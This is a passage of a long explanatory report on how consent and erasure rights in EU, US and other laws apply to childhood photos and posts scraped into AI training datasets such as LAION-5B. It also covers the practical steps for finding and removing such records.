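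The ruling is only a limited defeat for later consent, because the families hadn't pleaded privacy, which the judges noted is a separate interest. Notice & Comment's *Newborn Screening Programs*, a law blog's analysis of the case, argues that a reasonable expectation of privacy should be enough without a property right. It also reports the trial court's finding that Michigan's programme had approved every request for blood spots over 11 years but had no known record of how many samples had reached outside researchers.

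In New Jersey, parents sued in November 2023 over newborns' blood samples that the state kept for 23 years. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice say that Texas was caught giving babies' blood to the Pentagon, a use far removed from disease testing. A federal judge followed the Michigan reasoning in September 2025, and the parents have since amended their complaint. The state had already changed its policy, and now keeps spots for two years after a negative test and ten years after a positive one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended in 2025 that states let people have their samples destroyed when they reach adulthood.

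#### Where the comparison breaks down

A biobank usually knows whose sample it has. Michigan's cards carry a code that the state can match to a child, and a US transplant registry checks every month for patients who have turned 18 and marks them "Reconsent Pending" (CIBMTR's *When is reconsent required?*). A curator has no list of the people in a training corpus. A row about Ana may contain her name but not her date of birth or address, and Rui's row may not even have a name.

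A biobank can also destroy a blood spot completely, but nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of Ana's photo or whatever models have learned from it.

The difference is smaller once a sample has been used. Michigan keeps the test data after destroying the blood. *Development of the Precision Link Biobank at Boston Children's Hospital* says that research may continue on samples and data already sent out, even though the hospital must ask again at 18 before collecting more. Cell lines are perhaps the closest parallel to a trained model, because researchers grow them from a donor's cells and can keep using them for years. *From consent to participatory governance* reports interviews with people who work with them. None knew of a standard procedure for asking donors again, and some were reluctant to try because the donors might say no.

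### Whether consent is the wrong tool

There is a serious case against relying on individual consent at all. Anyone may read a public web page without asking the people mentioned on it. If a teacher reads Ana's forum post and learns something about how teenagers see school, Ana has no grounds for complaint. A defender of scraping can argue that a model does much the same with billions of posts.

The comparison with a teacher is fairest where a model learns only general patterns, and weakest where it can repeat a child's name or reproduce a face. It also leaves out copying, since the teacher doesn't keep a permanent copy of everything she reads or hand it to strangers, while people who publish a dataset do both. The right to read a page therefore gives some support to learning from it, but much less to publishing a table that includes children's names.

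A second argument is that one record hardly matters. One record does have little effect on a large model, so the developer would lose almost nothing by leaving Ana out. The argument therefore can't justify ignoring a refusal, though it may explain why a developer wouldn't go looking for millions of people to ask.

One person's consent can't control what a model learns from everyone else. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum have argued, about big data in general, that if a few people disclose enough about themselves, a company can infer similar things about people who disclosed nothing. They call this the tyranny of the minority. So Rui's refusal can't stop an image generator from depicting boys his age.

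Consent is therefore a poor way to decide whether models should be able to depict children at all. That decision needs rules that apply to everyone, such as limits on what developers may collect or what their models may produce. But Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument is much weaker against a refusal that concerns Ana's own name, face or words, because other families' consent doesn't put her name in a caption.

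Medical research combines the two approaches, because an ethics board can waive consent, but only under conditions that protect everyone. According to Kasperbauer and Halverson's summary of the US rules, the research must involve no more than minimal risk and must not be practicable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information, it must also not be practicable without that information. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and where appropriate, participants should be given information afterwards.

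These rules generally don't bind a company that scrapes the web, but they are a reasonable standard to judge it by. A curator would easily meet the condition that asking for consent is impracticable, because a web crawl includes too many people to ask. Whether it would meet the condition on risk is debatable. The condition on identifiable information is much harder to meet, because a model can learn what a class photo looks like without the pupils' names, and Google replaced names with general words when it compiled CC3M. In medical research, a board also decides whether researchers can go without consent, while a developer that scrapes photos of children usually decides for itself whether it needed to ask.

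## The legal right to erase a childhood record

If Ana decides she does mind, she can demand deletion. The right to erasure is a person's legal right to have whoever holds their personal data delete it. Several countries and US states have some version of this right, but lawmakers mostly wrote these laws with websites in mind. It is often unclear how they apply to a dataset on a stranger's disk, and even less clear how they apply to a trained model.

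The siblings live in the EU, which has one of the broadest rights to erasure. The right is in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers older records that somebody still stores, such as the class photo from 2012. Its duties fall on controllers, the people or organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. The school, the forum, the curator and the developer are all controllers.

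### Grown children in the GDPR

The right to erasure belongs to the person the data is about, whatever their age. Recital 65 of the GDPR, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the regulation's articles, describes someone who consented as a child without fully seeing the risks and later wants the data removed (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*). That person can use the right "notwithstanding the fact that he or she is no longer a child". The UK's version of the GDPR has the same wording, according to the British regulator's guidance, ICO's *How does the right to erasure apply to children*.

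The recital doesn't describe the siblings exactly, because neither ever consented to training. But it gives the grown child as a particular example and doesn't limit the right to people who once consented.

Rui doesn't have to wait until 2032 to request erasure, because the GDPR sets no minimum age for doing so. In practice, a parent usually writes on behalf of a 12-year-old, which is awkward if the same parent published the photo. The parent couldn't defend the blog as a private family matter. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but the EU's top court ruled in 2003, under an earlier law, that publishing on the open internet isn't such an activity.

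The right is not automatic, however. Article 17 requires erasure only if at least one of six grounds applies:

- the controller no longer needs the data for its purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue;
- the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires deletion;
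- the data was collected in relation to an online service offered to a child.

### Why the children's ground fits the post but not the photo

The last ground covers only some childhood records, because it refers to Article 8, which concerns online services offered directly to a child. Article 8 also sets the age at which a child can consent to such a service alone. The default is 16, and member states may lower it to as low as 13.

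Ana wrote her post at 14 on a forum that had offered her an account. If her country's age threshold was 13, she could have agreed to the forum's use of her data herself, but if it was 16, the forum would have needed a parent's permission. She used the service as a child in either case, so at 22 she can probably ask the forum to delete the post on this ground.

In 2012, Ana's school put a photo of her class on a website page for families. The difficulty is clearest in Ireland's version of the rule, the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers data collected in relation to the offer of a service "to that data subject". The school offered Ana no online service, and she was not a user of the website. Rui's photo has the same problem, because the company hosting the blog offered its service to his parent.

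Even for the forum post, this ground for erasure is less certain against a developer that scraped it. Article 17 doesn't specify who must have collected the data. Because the forum collected the post while offering Ana a service, a generous reading would require anyone who now has a copy to delete it. A narrow reading would exclude the developer, which collected the post itself in 2023 and had never offered her a service.

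A similar argument arose over search engines. Draft guidance from the EDPB, the EU's board of privacy regulators, treated indexing web pages as a service offered to a child. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, objected that search engines don't index pages to offer the child anything and don't rely on consent, which is what Article 8 is about. Both points apply at least as well to a developer that scrapes a forum, so the narrow reading seems more likely to prevail.

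DIGITALEUROPE accepted that many requests about children probably succeed anyway, but on the ground that the person objects to the processing. In a factsheet on search engines, the EDPB (2026) likewise advises that data collected when the person was a child "usually warrants delisting". Delisting only removes a link from the search results for a person's name, so the page stays online and a crawler that already has its address can still fetch it.

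### Objecting to the class photo

Ana has several options against the school. If her parents consented to the photo on her behalf, she can withdraw that consent now. She can also argue that the school no longer needs to show the class of 2012 to the public.

A person who wants her childhood record erased has a weak case against the curator or the developer if she argues that she has withdrawn consent or that they no longer need the data. They never had consent that she could withdraw, and they can answer that they still need training data for the next model. Her main route is to object under Article 21, which applies when a controller relies on its own "legitimate interest", as private developers mostly do.

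Ana has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation. The burden of proof is then on the developer, as the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain. The controller must erase the data unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing to process it that override the person's interests, whereas the previous law required people to show compelling grounds for their objection. The guidelines deal with search engines, but the wording of Articles 17 and 21 is the same for all controllers.

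Ana's objection ought to succeed for the copy of her photo in a dataset. She was eight, the caption includes her name, and she had no part in publishing the picture. One photo hardly matters to the model, so the developer would struggle to find a compelling reason to keep it. The developer might argue that it needs the whole dataset, which is made up of single records, but one objection removes only one person's data. If millions of people objected, that would be evidence about how people weigh the matter.

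*A Child's Right to be Forgotten* stresses that the right has exceptions. The right does not apply where a controller needs the data for freedom of expression, so a local newspaper could probably keep an old report of a school race with Ana's name in it. Academic curators might cite the exception for scientific research, but it applies only insofar as erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and deleting one row out of 12.8 billion does neither.

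Article 11 is a more practical obstacle. A controller that has no need to identify the people in its data doesn't have to gather extra information just to answer their requests. In that case, the rights of access and erasure don't apply unless the person supplies information that identifies them. Ana may therefore have to send a company her name, the address of the school's page, or even another picture of herself at eight to have her data erased. The right to object still applies, but a developer that can show it can't identify her may still refuse to act on her objection.

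### Copies that strangers hold

An erasure request binds only the controller that receives it. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, the scraper and the developer that reuses its data are, in principle, each responsible for their own processing. Ana would have to write to the school, the curator and every developer she could identify.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a controller that made a person's data public and now has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers with copies that the person wants those deleted too. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. According to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, the aim is to put more responsibility on the original publisher, so that people don't have to make one request after another.

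This duty requires the school or the curator of a public dataset to pass on the erasure request, but not to retrieve copies. The school could write to Common Crawl if its staff knew about it, but they wouldn't know who else had copied the page. The curator could put a notice on the download page, which would reach people who came back for a new version.

The GDPR covers organisations outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company that sells a chatbot in Europe is probably covered, although lawyers can dispute whether the training is part of that business. A hobbyist outside Europe who downloaded the table in 2023 and has no dealings with Europe is almost certainly not covered.

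### What the regulators' draft would change

The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, adopted on 7 July 2026, are the closest thing to official instructions on these questions. The EDPB took comments until 30 October and does not appear to have published a final text by early December. IAPP's commentary on the draft, *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, describes major changes as unlikely.

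According to the draft, consent would "most probably not" be a usable legal basis for scraping, because scrapers have no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them all beforehand. The regulators would still let a developer rely on legitimate interest if the interest is lawful and real, the developer needs the personal data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the developer's.

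A child's interests weigh more in that last step, but the draft gives no figure or rule for how much more. It also leaves open whether Ana, who was an adult by 2023, counts as a child. Her best argument is that the draft's discussion of the nature of the data lists personal data "relating to minors" as a reason to consider scraping more intrusive, and a photo of an eight-year-old fits that description however old she is now.

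The EDPB's worked examples also help Ana. In one, a developer of a text model generally passes the legitimate interest test, but it uses only material that people have manifestly made public themselves and adds safeguards against memorisation. Ana's school published her photo, so a developer that used it couldn't rely on this example. In another, an organisation collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and adds no protection, and the EDPB concludes that it can't rely on legitimate interest.

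If a developer fails the test and doesn't add enough safeguards to make up for it, the processing is unlawful. Ana would then have a separate ground for erasure and wouldn't need to object. The draft recommends several precautions that could change the test's outcome, including leaving out sites used mainly by minors.

Other parts of the draft are less helpful. In one example, a developer gathers twenty years of forum and social media pages without direct identifiers. Telling everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may publish a notice on its website instead. Someone who never reads that notice won't know there is anything to object to. The draft also excludes public bodies and organisations that scrape data only to make it available to others. The second exclusion seems to cover Common Crawl, although the GDPR itself may still apply to it.

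The child in CommonPool whose caption names a medical condition would have a stronger claim than Ana. The GDPR bans controllers from using special categories of data, which include health data, unless an exception applies. Under the draft, developers would have to delete such data on request if the request makes it plausible that the data belongs to a special category.

The draft offers much less for trained models. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary from Privacy World, praises the draft for openly acknowledging how hard it is to delete personal data from such models, but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to match. If special-category data turns up in a model's answers, the EDPB expects the company to block those answers immediately, for instance with a better output filter. It mentions removing the data from the model itself as a longer-term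 option to consider as technology improves.

### Whether a model contains personal data

The right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to a model only if the model contains some. European regulators have disagreed about whether models do.

In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, and the model keeps only numbers that represent relations between them. The authority concluded that people therefore can't demand erasure from the model itself, though they can still make demands about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. It acknowledged attacks that extract training data, but considered them too laborious to change the legal position. It added that unlawful training doesn't by itself make using the finished model unlawful.

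The EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to examine each one. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training corpus is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, deliberately or by accident. In assessing this, regulators have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

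The EDPB has the better argument. Hamburg's point about tokens would also exclude a compressed photograph on a disk, which consists only of numbers but can clearly be personal data. The test is whether someone can get the information back. Researchers had already recovered people's contact details from ChatGPT for $200, so this does not take an enormous effort.

Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's parameters were not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because the model doesn't store those pictures. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. Both were first-instance copyright rulings, on different models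 and under different laws, so neither decides what counts as personal data.

The EDPB's approach still doesn't help Ana much. A model could fail the anonymity test because it has memorised other people's phone numbers, yet retain almost nothing of a class photo that appeared once. The right to erasure covers only data about the person who asks. The developer could truthfully tell Ana that its model contains personal data but that it has found none of hers, and she would have no easy way to check.

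Even so, under the opinion, a regulator can order a developer that used data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset and, in serious cases, the model. It can do this without first working out what the model has retained about each person.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. According to EAIF (2026), a network of European AI associations, the proposed conditions include a balancing test, extra safeguards and a right to object that the developer can't override.

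The EU's data protection bodies saw no need for the new article, according to a summary of their February 2026 opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept it, the bodies wanted more clarity about the balancing test and the right to object. In April, a draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, still rejected the article (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). But on 21 October the Council agreed on a position that includes a version of it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

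*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that many companies already rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the change would write a disputed practice into law. In May 2025, a German appeal court accepted that basis for Meta's use of public posts, though only in urgent proceedings. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the Council's position as weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation".

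White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would also keep the existing definition of personal data. Its text therefore wouldn't resolve the dispute about models. None of this is law yet, because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which Cornelißen expects to settle its position in February 2027.

The right to object matters most to Ana. Under the current Article 21, she has to describe her particular situation, and the developer can try to show that its reasons outweigh hers. Under the Commission's proposal, her objection alone would be enough. The reform, which campaigners dislike for good reasons, could therefore make it easier for her to refuse, if this right survives the negotiations and she knows who has her photo.

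### The United States

The US has no general national right to erasure. Its best-known protection for children's data is the COPPA rule, which covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission said that disclosing data to train or develop AI isn't integral. The amended rule also forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely.

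A parent can ask the service to delete what it collected, but the rule gives the child no such right after growing up. Even if the siblings had lived in the US, the rule wouldn't have covered any of their records. Ana was 14 when she wrote her post. The school published her class photo and a parent published Rui's picture, so no service had collected either one from a child.

#### California's removal right and its privacy law

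Since 2015, California has required websites aimed at minors, and those whose operators know a user is a minor, to let registered users under 18 remove what they have posted. As worded, the law gives this right only to minors, so it seems to end when they turn 18, just when many people would start to want it.

The site can comply by hiding the post from other users and the public while keeping it on its servers. A company could therefore hide a teenager's post and still train on it without breaking this law. The right also doesn't cover content that someone else posted, or copies that others have made.

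California's general privacy law, the CCPA, has no upper age limit. Since January 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems that can output it, so it addresses models more clearly than the GDPR does. But the CCPA's deletion right covers only information that a business collected from the person, and a scraped class photo came from the school. The law also exempts publicly available information, including information that a business reasonably believes was made public by the person or by widely distributed media. A school website may or may not count as such media. The forum post is almost certainly exempt because Ana published it herself. The law also generally doesn't cover nonprofits such as Common Crawl.

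#### Oregon's broader category

Most other states with general privacy laws also exclude publicly available information in some form. Their laws tend to give extra protection to data collected from a known child but, like COPPA, not to data about a child collected from other sources.

Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, avoids that gap. It treats all personal data of a known child as sensitive, whoever supplied it. A company therefore needs a parent's consent to use the data, and the state's attorney general has advised that this applies to training AI. The law's deletion right also covers data that a company obtained from another source.

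This rule would suit a class photo better than any other American rule, but the words "known" and "child" narrow it considerably. A child is someone under 13, and it isn't clear that the extra protection continues after the person turns 13. A company that never looks at its pictures may argue that it didn't know they showed children, but that argument is weak if a caption gives a child's age, as one of the LAION captions did. Oregon also excludes information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. If a school published an eight-year-old's photo, she arguably didn't make it public herself, though a developer would no doubt dispute that.

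#### Children of paid family content

Some states have given a deletion right to people whose parents earned money by filming them. Minnesota's law, which took effect in July 2025, lets anyone aged 13 or older who appeared in such content as a minor require whoever controls the account to delete the content. Utah passed a deletion right for adults in the same year.

Unlike most of the others, these laws let a grown child override a parent who had every right to publish at the time. Rui's blog photo would qualify only if the family had made money from the blog, and it is hard to see why that should matter to him. Money gives the state a reason to step in, much as it does with child actors, but a child whose parents posted for free loses just as much privacy. The laws apply to the account, so they don't cover a dataset that already has the video.

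### South Korea, Australia and Brazil

In April 2023, South Korea's privacy regulator started a service to help people remove what they posted online when they were young. It expanded the service in January 2024, and people under 30 can now ask for help with posts they wrote before they turned 19. They give the post's address and show that they wrote it, and the regulator asks the website to delete the post or hide it from searches.

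The service is useful for old accounts whose passwords nobody remembers. It is meant for records like Ana's forum post, but not her class photo or Rui's picture, because somebody else published them. The service deals with the website, so it doesn't remove copies in a training corpus.

Australia has no general right to erasure. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to create one, but left it out of the privacy reforms that parliament passed in 2024. For now, organisations have a duty to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need, but individuals have no general right to demand that they do so. The reforms did require the privacy regulator to write a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The code is for social media and other online services that children are likely to use. It may not cover a company that scrapes photos of children but offers no such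 service, so the kind of collection Human Rights Watch found in Australia may fall outside it.

Brazil's new children's statute, the Digital ECA, became law in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It covers online products and services aimed at children or that children are likely to use. Services must remove content that violates children's rights after a notice from the victim, the victim's representatives, prosecutors or child-protection groups, without waiting for a court order. That helps with abuse and sexualised fakes, but an ordinary class photo isn't obviously a violation, and the statute has no separate procedure for adults who want their childhood records removed. They would have to rely on Brazil's general data protection law, which lets people demand deletion of data that is excessive or has been used unlawfully.

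Brazil's regulator has achieved more for children by dealing with a developer directly. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, partly because of the risk to children. At the end of August it let Meta resume under a plan that excluded the accounts of users under 18. Children didn't have to request this, but the plan, like Meta's rule elsewhere, didn't exclude photos of children on adults' accounts.

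### Suing for damages

When deletion can't undo what has happened, a person may still be able to claim money. A proposed class action against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, will test this for the worst kind of childhood record.

The plaintiff, using the name Jane Doe, filed the case in a federal court in San Jose on 26 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). Someone abused her from preschool age and recorded it to distribute the images, which have circulated since at least the early 2000s. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that the FBI still notifies her when they turn up.

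She alleges that xAI trained Grok on these images and that Grok has generated new ones depicting her. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes her further claim that xAI puts Grok's abusive output back into training. The complaint gives little detail about how her images entered the training data. xAI didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment. In January its owner, Elon Musk, had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

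In the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, the plaintiff argues that if abuse material entered training, "its influence likely will persist and contribute to future abusive outputs". Removing individual pictures therefore wouldn't be enough. A court could award her money even if the developer can't remove that influence, but she also wants court orders to prevent further harm and the destruction of all abuse material that Grok has generated, including any that xAI could use for training.

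Her claim rests on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of listed child exploitation offences sue. They can claim a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their actual losses. Victims can still sue as adults, and since 2022 there has been no deadline for claims that hadn't already expired. The proposed class includes thousands of people, and at $150 million for every thousand successful claimants, the total could be large even for xAI.

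In one respect, this claim is easier to prove than a claim about a model's contents. Knowingly possessing the images can be an offence whether or not the model memorised them, and investigators can look for known images using digital fingerprints held by authorities. Proving knowledge is harder, because a company that gathered billions of files by machine can reply that it had no idea what was among them. The plaintiff's lawyers allege that xAI did know, and much may depend on its internal records about filtering.

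Michigan Public (2026) reported in July on a separate class action over sexual images that users allegedly made with AI tools. One plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 explicit images. The plaintiffs want compensation and better safeguards, and their case doesn't depend on the companies' training data. Victims can also use the Take It Down Act. Since May 2026, this federal law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

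Ana couldn't bring a case like Jane Doe's, because possessing a class photo isn't a crime and no statute sets damages for it. The GDPR does allow compensation for harm, including distress. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court considered the case of a Facebook user whose data strangers had scraped. It held that losing control of one's data can be enough for a claim, and suggested that around €100 might be appropriate. Hardly anyone would go to court for that alone, so for an ordinary childhood record the threat of damages matters only if many people can sue together.

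### Four questions about each right

| Right | Who holds it | After 18? | Copies held by strangers? | A trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: erasure of data from an online service offered to a child | The person who used the service as a child | Yes | Uncertain; the publisher must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers | Only if it contains the person's data |
| EU: erasure after an objection | The person the data is about | Yes | Yes, by a separate request to each controller under EU law | Only if it contains the person's data |
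| US: COPPA | A parent of a child under 13 | No | No | No right against a model; disclosure for AI training needs separate consent |
| California: removal right for minors | A registered user under 18 | Apparently not | No | No |
| California: CCPA deletion | The person, or a parent for a young child | Yes | Not if the data is public or came from someone else | Yes in principle, with the same exceptions |
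| Oregon: deletion and sensitive data | The person, or a parent for a child | Deletion yes; extra protection uncertain | Yes, unless the data counts as public | Unsettled |
| Minnesota and Utah: paid family content | The person shown in it | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea: deletion service | The author of the post | Yes, until 30 | No | No |
| Australia: erasure right | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
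| Brazil: Digital ECA removal | The victim, representatives, prosecutors and child-protection groups | Unclear | Yes, on services it covers, after a notice | No |
| US: Take It Down Act | The person shown in an intimate image, or someone acting for them | Yes | Identical copies on the same platform | No |
| US: damages under Masha's Law | A victim of a listed child exploitation offence | Yes | Yes, if the holder committed a listed offence | Money only; the xAI case may test claims about training |

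## Taking records out of datasets

A right to erasure is of little use to Ana until she can say which record she wants erased. To have her class photo removed, she would have to learn that the dataset exists, find the photo, convince the curator that she is the child in it, persuade the curator to delete the row, and then reach everyone who already has a copy. Most people would never get past the first step, because nobody notifies the people in a dataset.

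### Searching for a childhood photo

Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that LAION-5B contains links and no pictures, so anyone checking the dataset has to follow the links to see what is there. Spawning, a company that makes tools for artists, built a search site for this purpose called Have I Been Trained? Government Technology's *Have your photos been used to train an AI?* reports that visitors typed in a name or uploaded a photo, and the site showed close matches from LAION-5B. LAION also offered a public search page, and its *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a new index for that page.

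LAION's search used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, so that pictures with similar content get similar vectors. It can turn a typed phrase into the same kind of vector. The search program then looks for the pictures whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness is:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the query's vector and b is the picture's. The program multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds up the results, and divides by both vectors' lengths. A result near 1 means the two are very alike.

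This measures what a whole picture looks like, not who is in it. If Ana still has the class photo and uploads it, the search should easily find the copy in the dataset. If she uploads a picture of herself at 22, the closest matches will mostly be other young women. Searching for her name isn't reliable either, since CLIP may connect a celebrity's name with a face but can't do that for a former pupil. A plain text search of the captions would work better if the caption includes her name.

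Without the old photo or a caption, Ana would need face recognition, which compares faces instead of whole pictures. She would have to provide a current photo of her face to search for her childhood photo, and the match would be less reliable because a face changes a lot between the ages of 8 and 22. The current photo is also more useful to a stranger than the old one because it shows what she looks like now. A careful operator could delete it right after the search, but she would have to trust that it had been deleted. The catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* lists Face Reveal, a feature that Have I Been Trained? launched in September 2025, but doesn't describe how it works.

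Someone looking for Ana could use the same search tool that helps her. Hong and colleagues raise this concern about LAION's search page, which LAION had presented as a way for people to find their data and start a removal request. The page is now offline, though anyone with the skills can still run the code on their own computer. Closing the page stopped casual snooping but also took away the first step of LAION's recommended removal process.

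Searching by web address would suit Ana much better. She knows the address of her school's website, and typing it in reveals very little about her. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping call it good practice for developers to publish a searchable list of the pages they scraped, with the date or period of collection. This could work even for a closed dataset, because the developer would publish only the list. But Ana wouldn't find a copy of the photo on a site she had never heard of.

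### Proving that the child is Ana

Once Ana has found the row, the curator may want proof that it concerns her. EU law lets the curator ask for more information if it can't identify her. Her name in the caption helps, but other people may share it. She could send a letter from the school, a print of the photo with her name on the back, or an identity document alongside other childhood pictures. Any of these would give the curator more data about her.

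How much proof is reasonable depends on what she wants. If she asked a company for a copy of everything it had about her, a mistake could send one person's data to another, so a careful check would make sense. If she asks a curator to delete one row out of 12.8 billion, a mistake has almost no effect on the dataset, so the row's address and caption ought to be enough. Someone could abuse this, for instance by requesting the deletion of thousands of other people's pictures, but a curator could check large requests more strictly.

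LAION has already deleted children's photos on fairly light evidence. Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links in 2024. LAION (2024) reports that only some of them contained private information about children, but it removed every match as a precaution. LAION does not mention any proof of identity from the children.

People who ask on their own behalf may get a different answer. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". LAION did not host the pictures, but it published their links and captions and could delete those, as it later did for Human Rights Watch.

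The website isn't always easy to deal with either. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes a woman who found a photo of her face in LAION's data. Her doctor had taken it in 2013 for her medical file, and she had signed a form limiting it to that use. He died in 2018, so she couldn't ask him how the photo ended up online. Ana is luckier, because her school probably still exists and has an office that answers letters.

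### What LAION removed

LAION took LAION-5B offline on 19 December 2023, after the Stanford study of abuse images. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links to suspected abuse material.

LAION found these links using hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file or a web address. Identical files have the same hash. Child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and LAION compared them with hashes it had computed for its own dataset in early 2023, so nobody at LAION had to open the pictures.

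LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse material in the original dataset, since many of the links are probably dead. The bound applies only to the exact files and addresses on the lists, because the method can't find a picture that nobody has reported and can miss a known picture that someone has resized. Kireev and colleagues published two kinds of hash with their dataset for a similar reason. One changes completely if anything in the file changes, while the other changes little after small edits. A curator who wanted to find every copy of Ana's photo would need the second kind.

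LAION also removed other links as a precaution, using a score for how likely each picture was to be unsafe. This cut about 65 million entries from the main research version and 176 million from a stricter version. LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion. That drop is larger than the number either filter removed, and LAION doesn't explain the difference in its announcement.

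The 399 links from Human Rights Watch are a tiny part of this. Human Rights Watch's figure of 720 doesn't contradict LAION's 399, because it counts children rather than links. Human Rights Watch took the removal as proof that curators can take children's personal data out of a training dataset. Curators can do this when someone gives them the links. But LAION didn't report any search of its own for ordinary photos of children, so a picture like Ana's would have stayed in unless someone had reported it or a filter had wrongly flagged it.

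#### People who kept the old version

LAION urged everyone who had the original dataset to delete it or switch to the new one. It also offered a way to clean an old copy by comparing the two tables and deleting every row missing from the new one. Tens of millions of harmless rows are missing too, so users can't tell from the comparison which few linked to abuse images.

The many other rows removed in the same update also hide the links to children. If LAION had removed only those 399 links, anyone with both versions could have found them within minutes, and someone looking for pictures that other people wanted gone would have had a short list. A curator should therefore wait to delete Ana's row until it can be deleted with many others.

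LAION can't make anyone clean an old copy, and it has no complete list of who has one. People who want the new version must now state their affiliation, which should make it easier to tell them about the next removal. A deletion by LAION also leaves other datasets, such as CommonPool, unchanged.

### When the picture disappears but the row stays

Ana can also ask the school to take the photo down, which would break CommonPool's link to it. In the April 2025 download, 21.4% of the links failed, and Hong and colleagues looked into why.

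Of those failures, 35.4% were dead links and 19.0% were refusals, in which the server answered but denied access. There were roughly 520,000 refusals, or 4% of the whole sample. The remaining failures had other causes, such as servers the script couldn't find, and a few may have come from the researchers' own connection.

Some of the refused pictures opened normally when the researchers tried them by hand, so the servers had probably blocked the download script. Hong and colleagues treat such a refusal as an explicit rejection of consent to scraping. That seems right about the website owner's wishes, but many owners block all automated visitors to save money or keep out spam, without thinking about the people in the pictures. Anyone with a browser can also still save a blocked picture.

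In all these cases the row stays in the table, with its caption, web address and the position of any face the curators' software detected.

The old address can also lead to another copy of the picture. Hong and colleagues looked up a random sample of 1,000 failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found records for 21.3% of them. The archive may not have saved the picture itself, but anyone with the address can check. Ana should therefore ask the curator to delete the row as well as asking the school to delete the picture. She would be wise to save a copy of the school's page first, because she may find it harder to prove that the row is about her once the page is gone.

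### Common Crawl's stored archive

For the forum post, Ana would have to deal with Common Crawl, which hides web addresses on request but doesn't edit its stored files. This led to a dispute in 2025 about what Common Crawl had told publishers.

PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises Alex Reisner's investigation in The Atlantic. In July 2024, the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked Common Crawl to remove its members' articles. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of the material had been removed from the archive. Other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Reisner found many of their articles still there, and the files' timestamps gave no sign that anyone had changed the stored content since 2016. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told him that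 nobody can delete anything from files in this format, but didn't explain where the percentages had come from.

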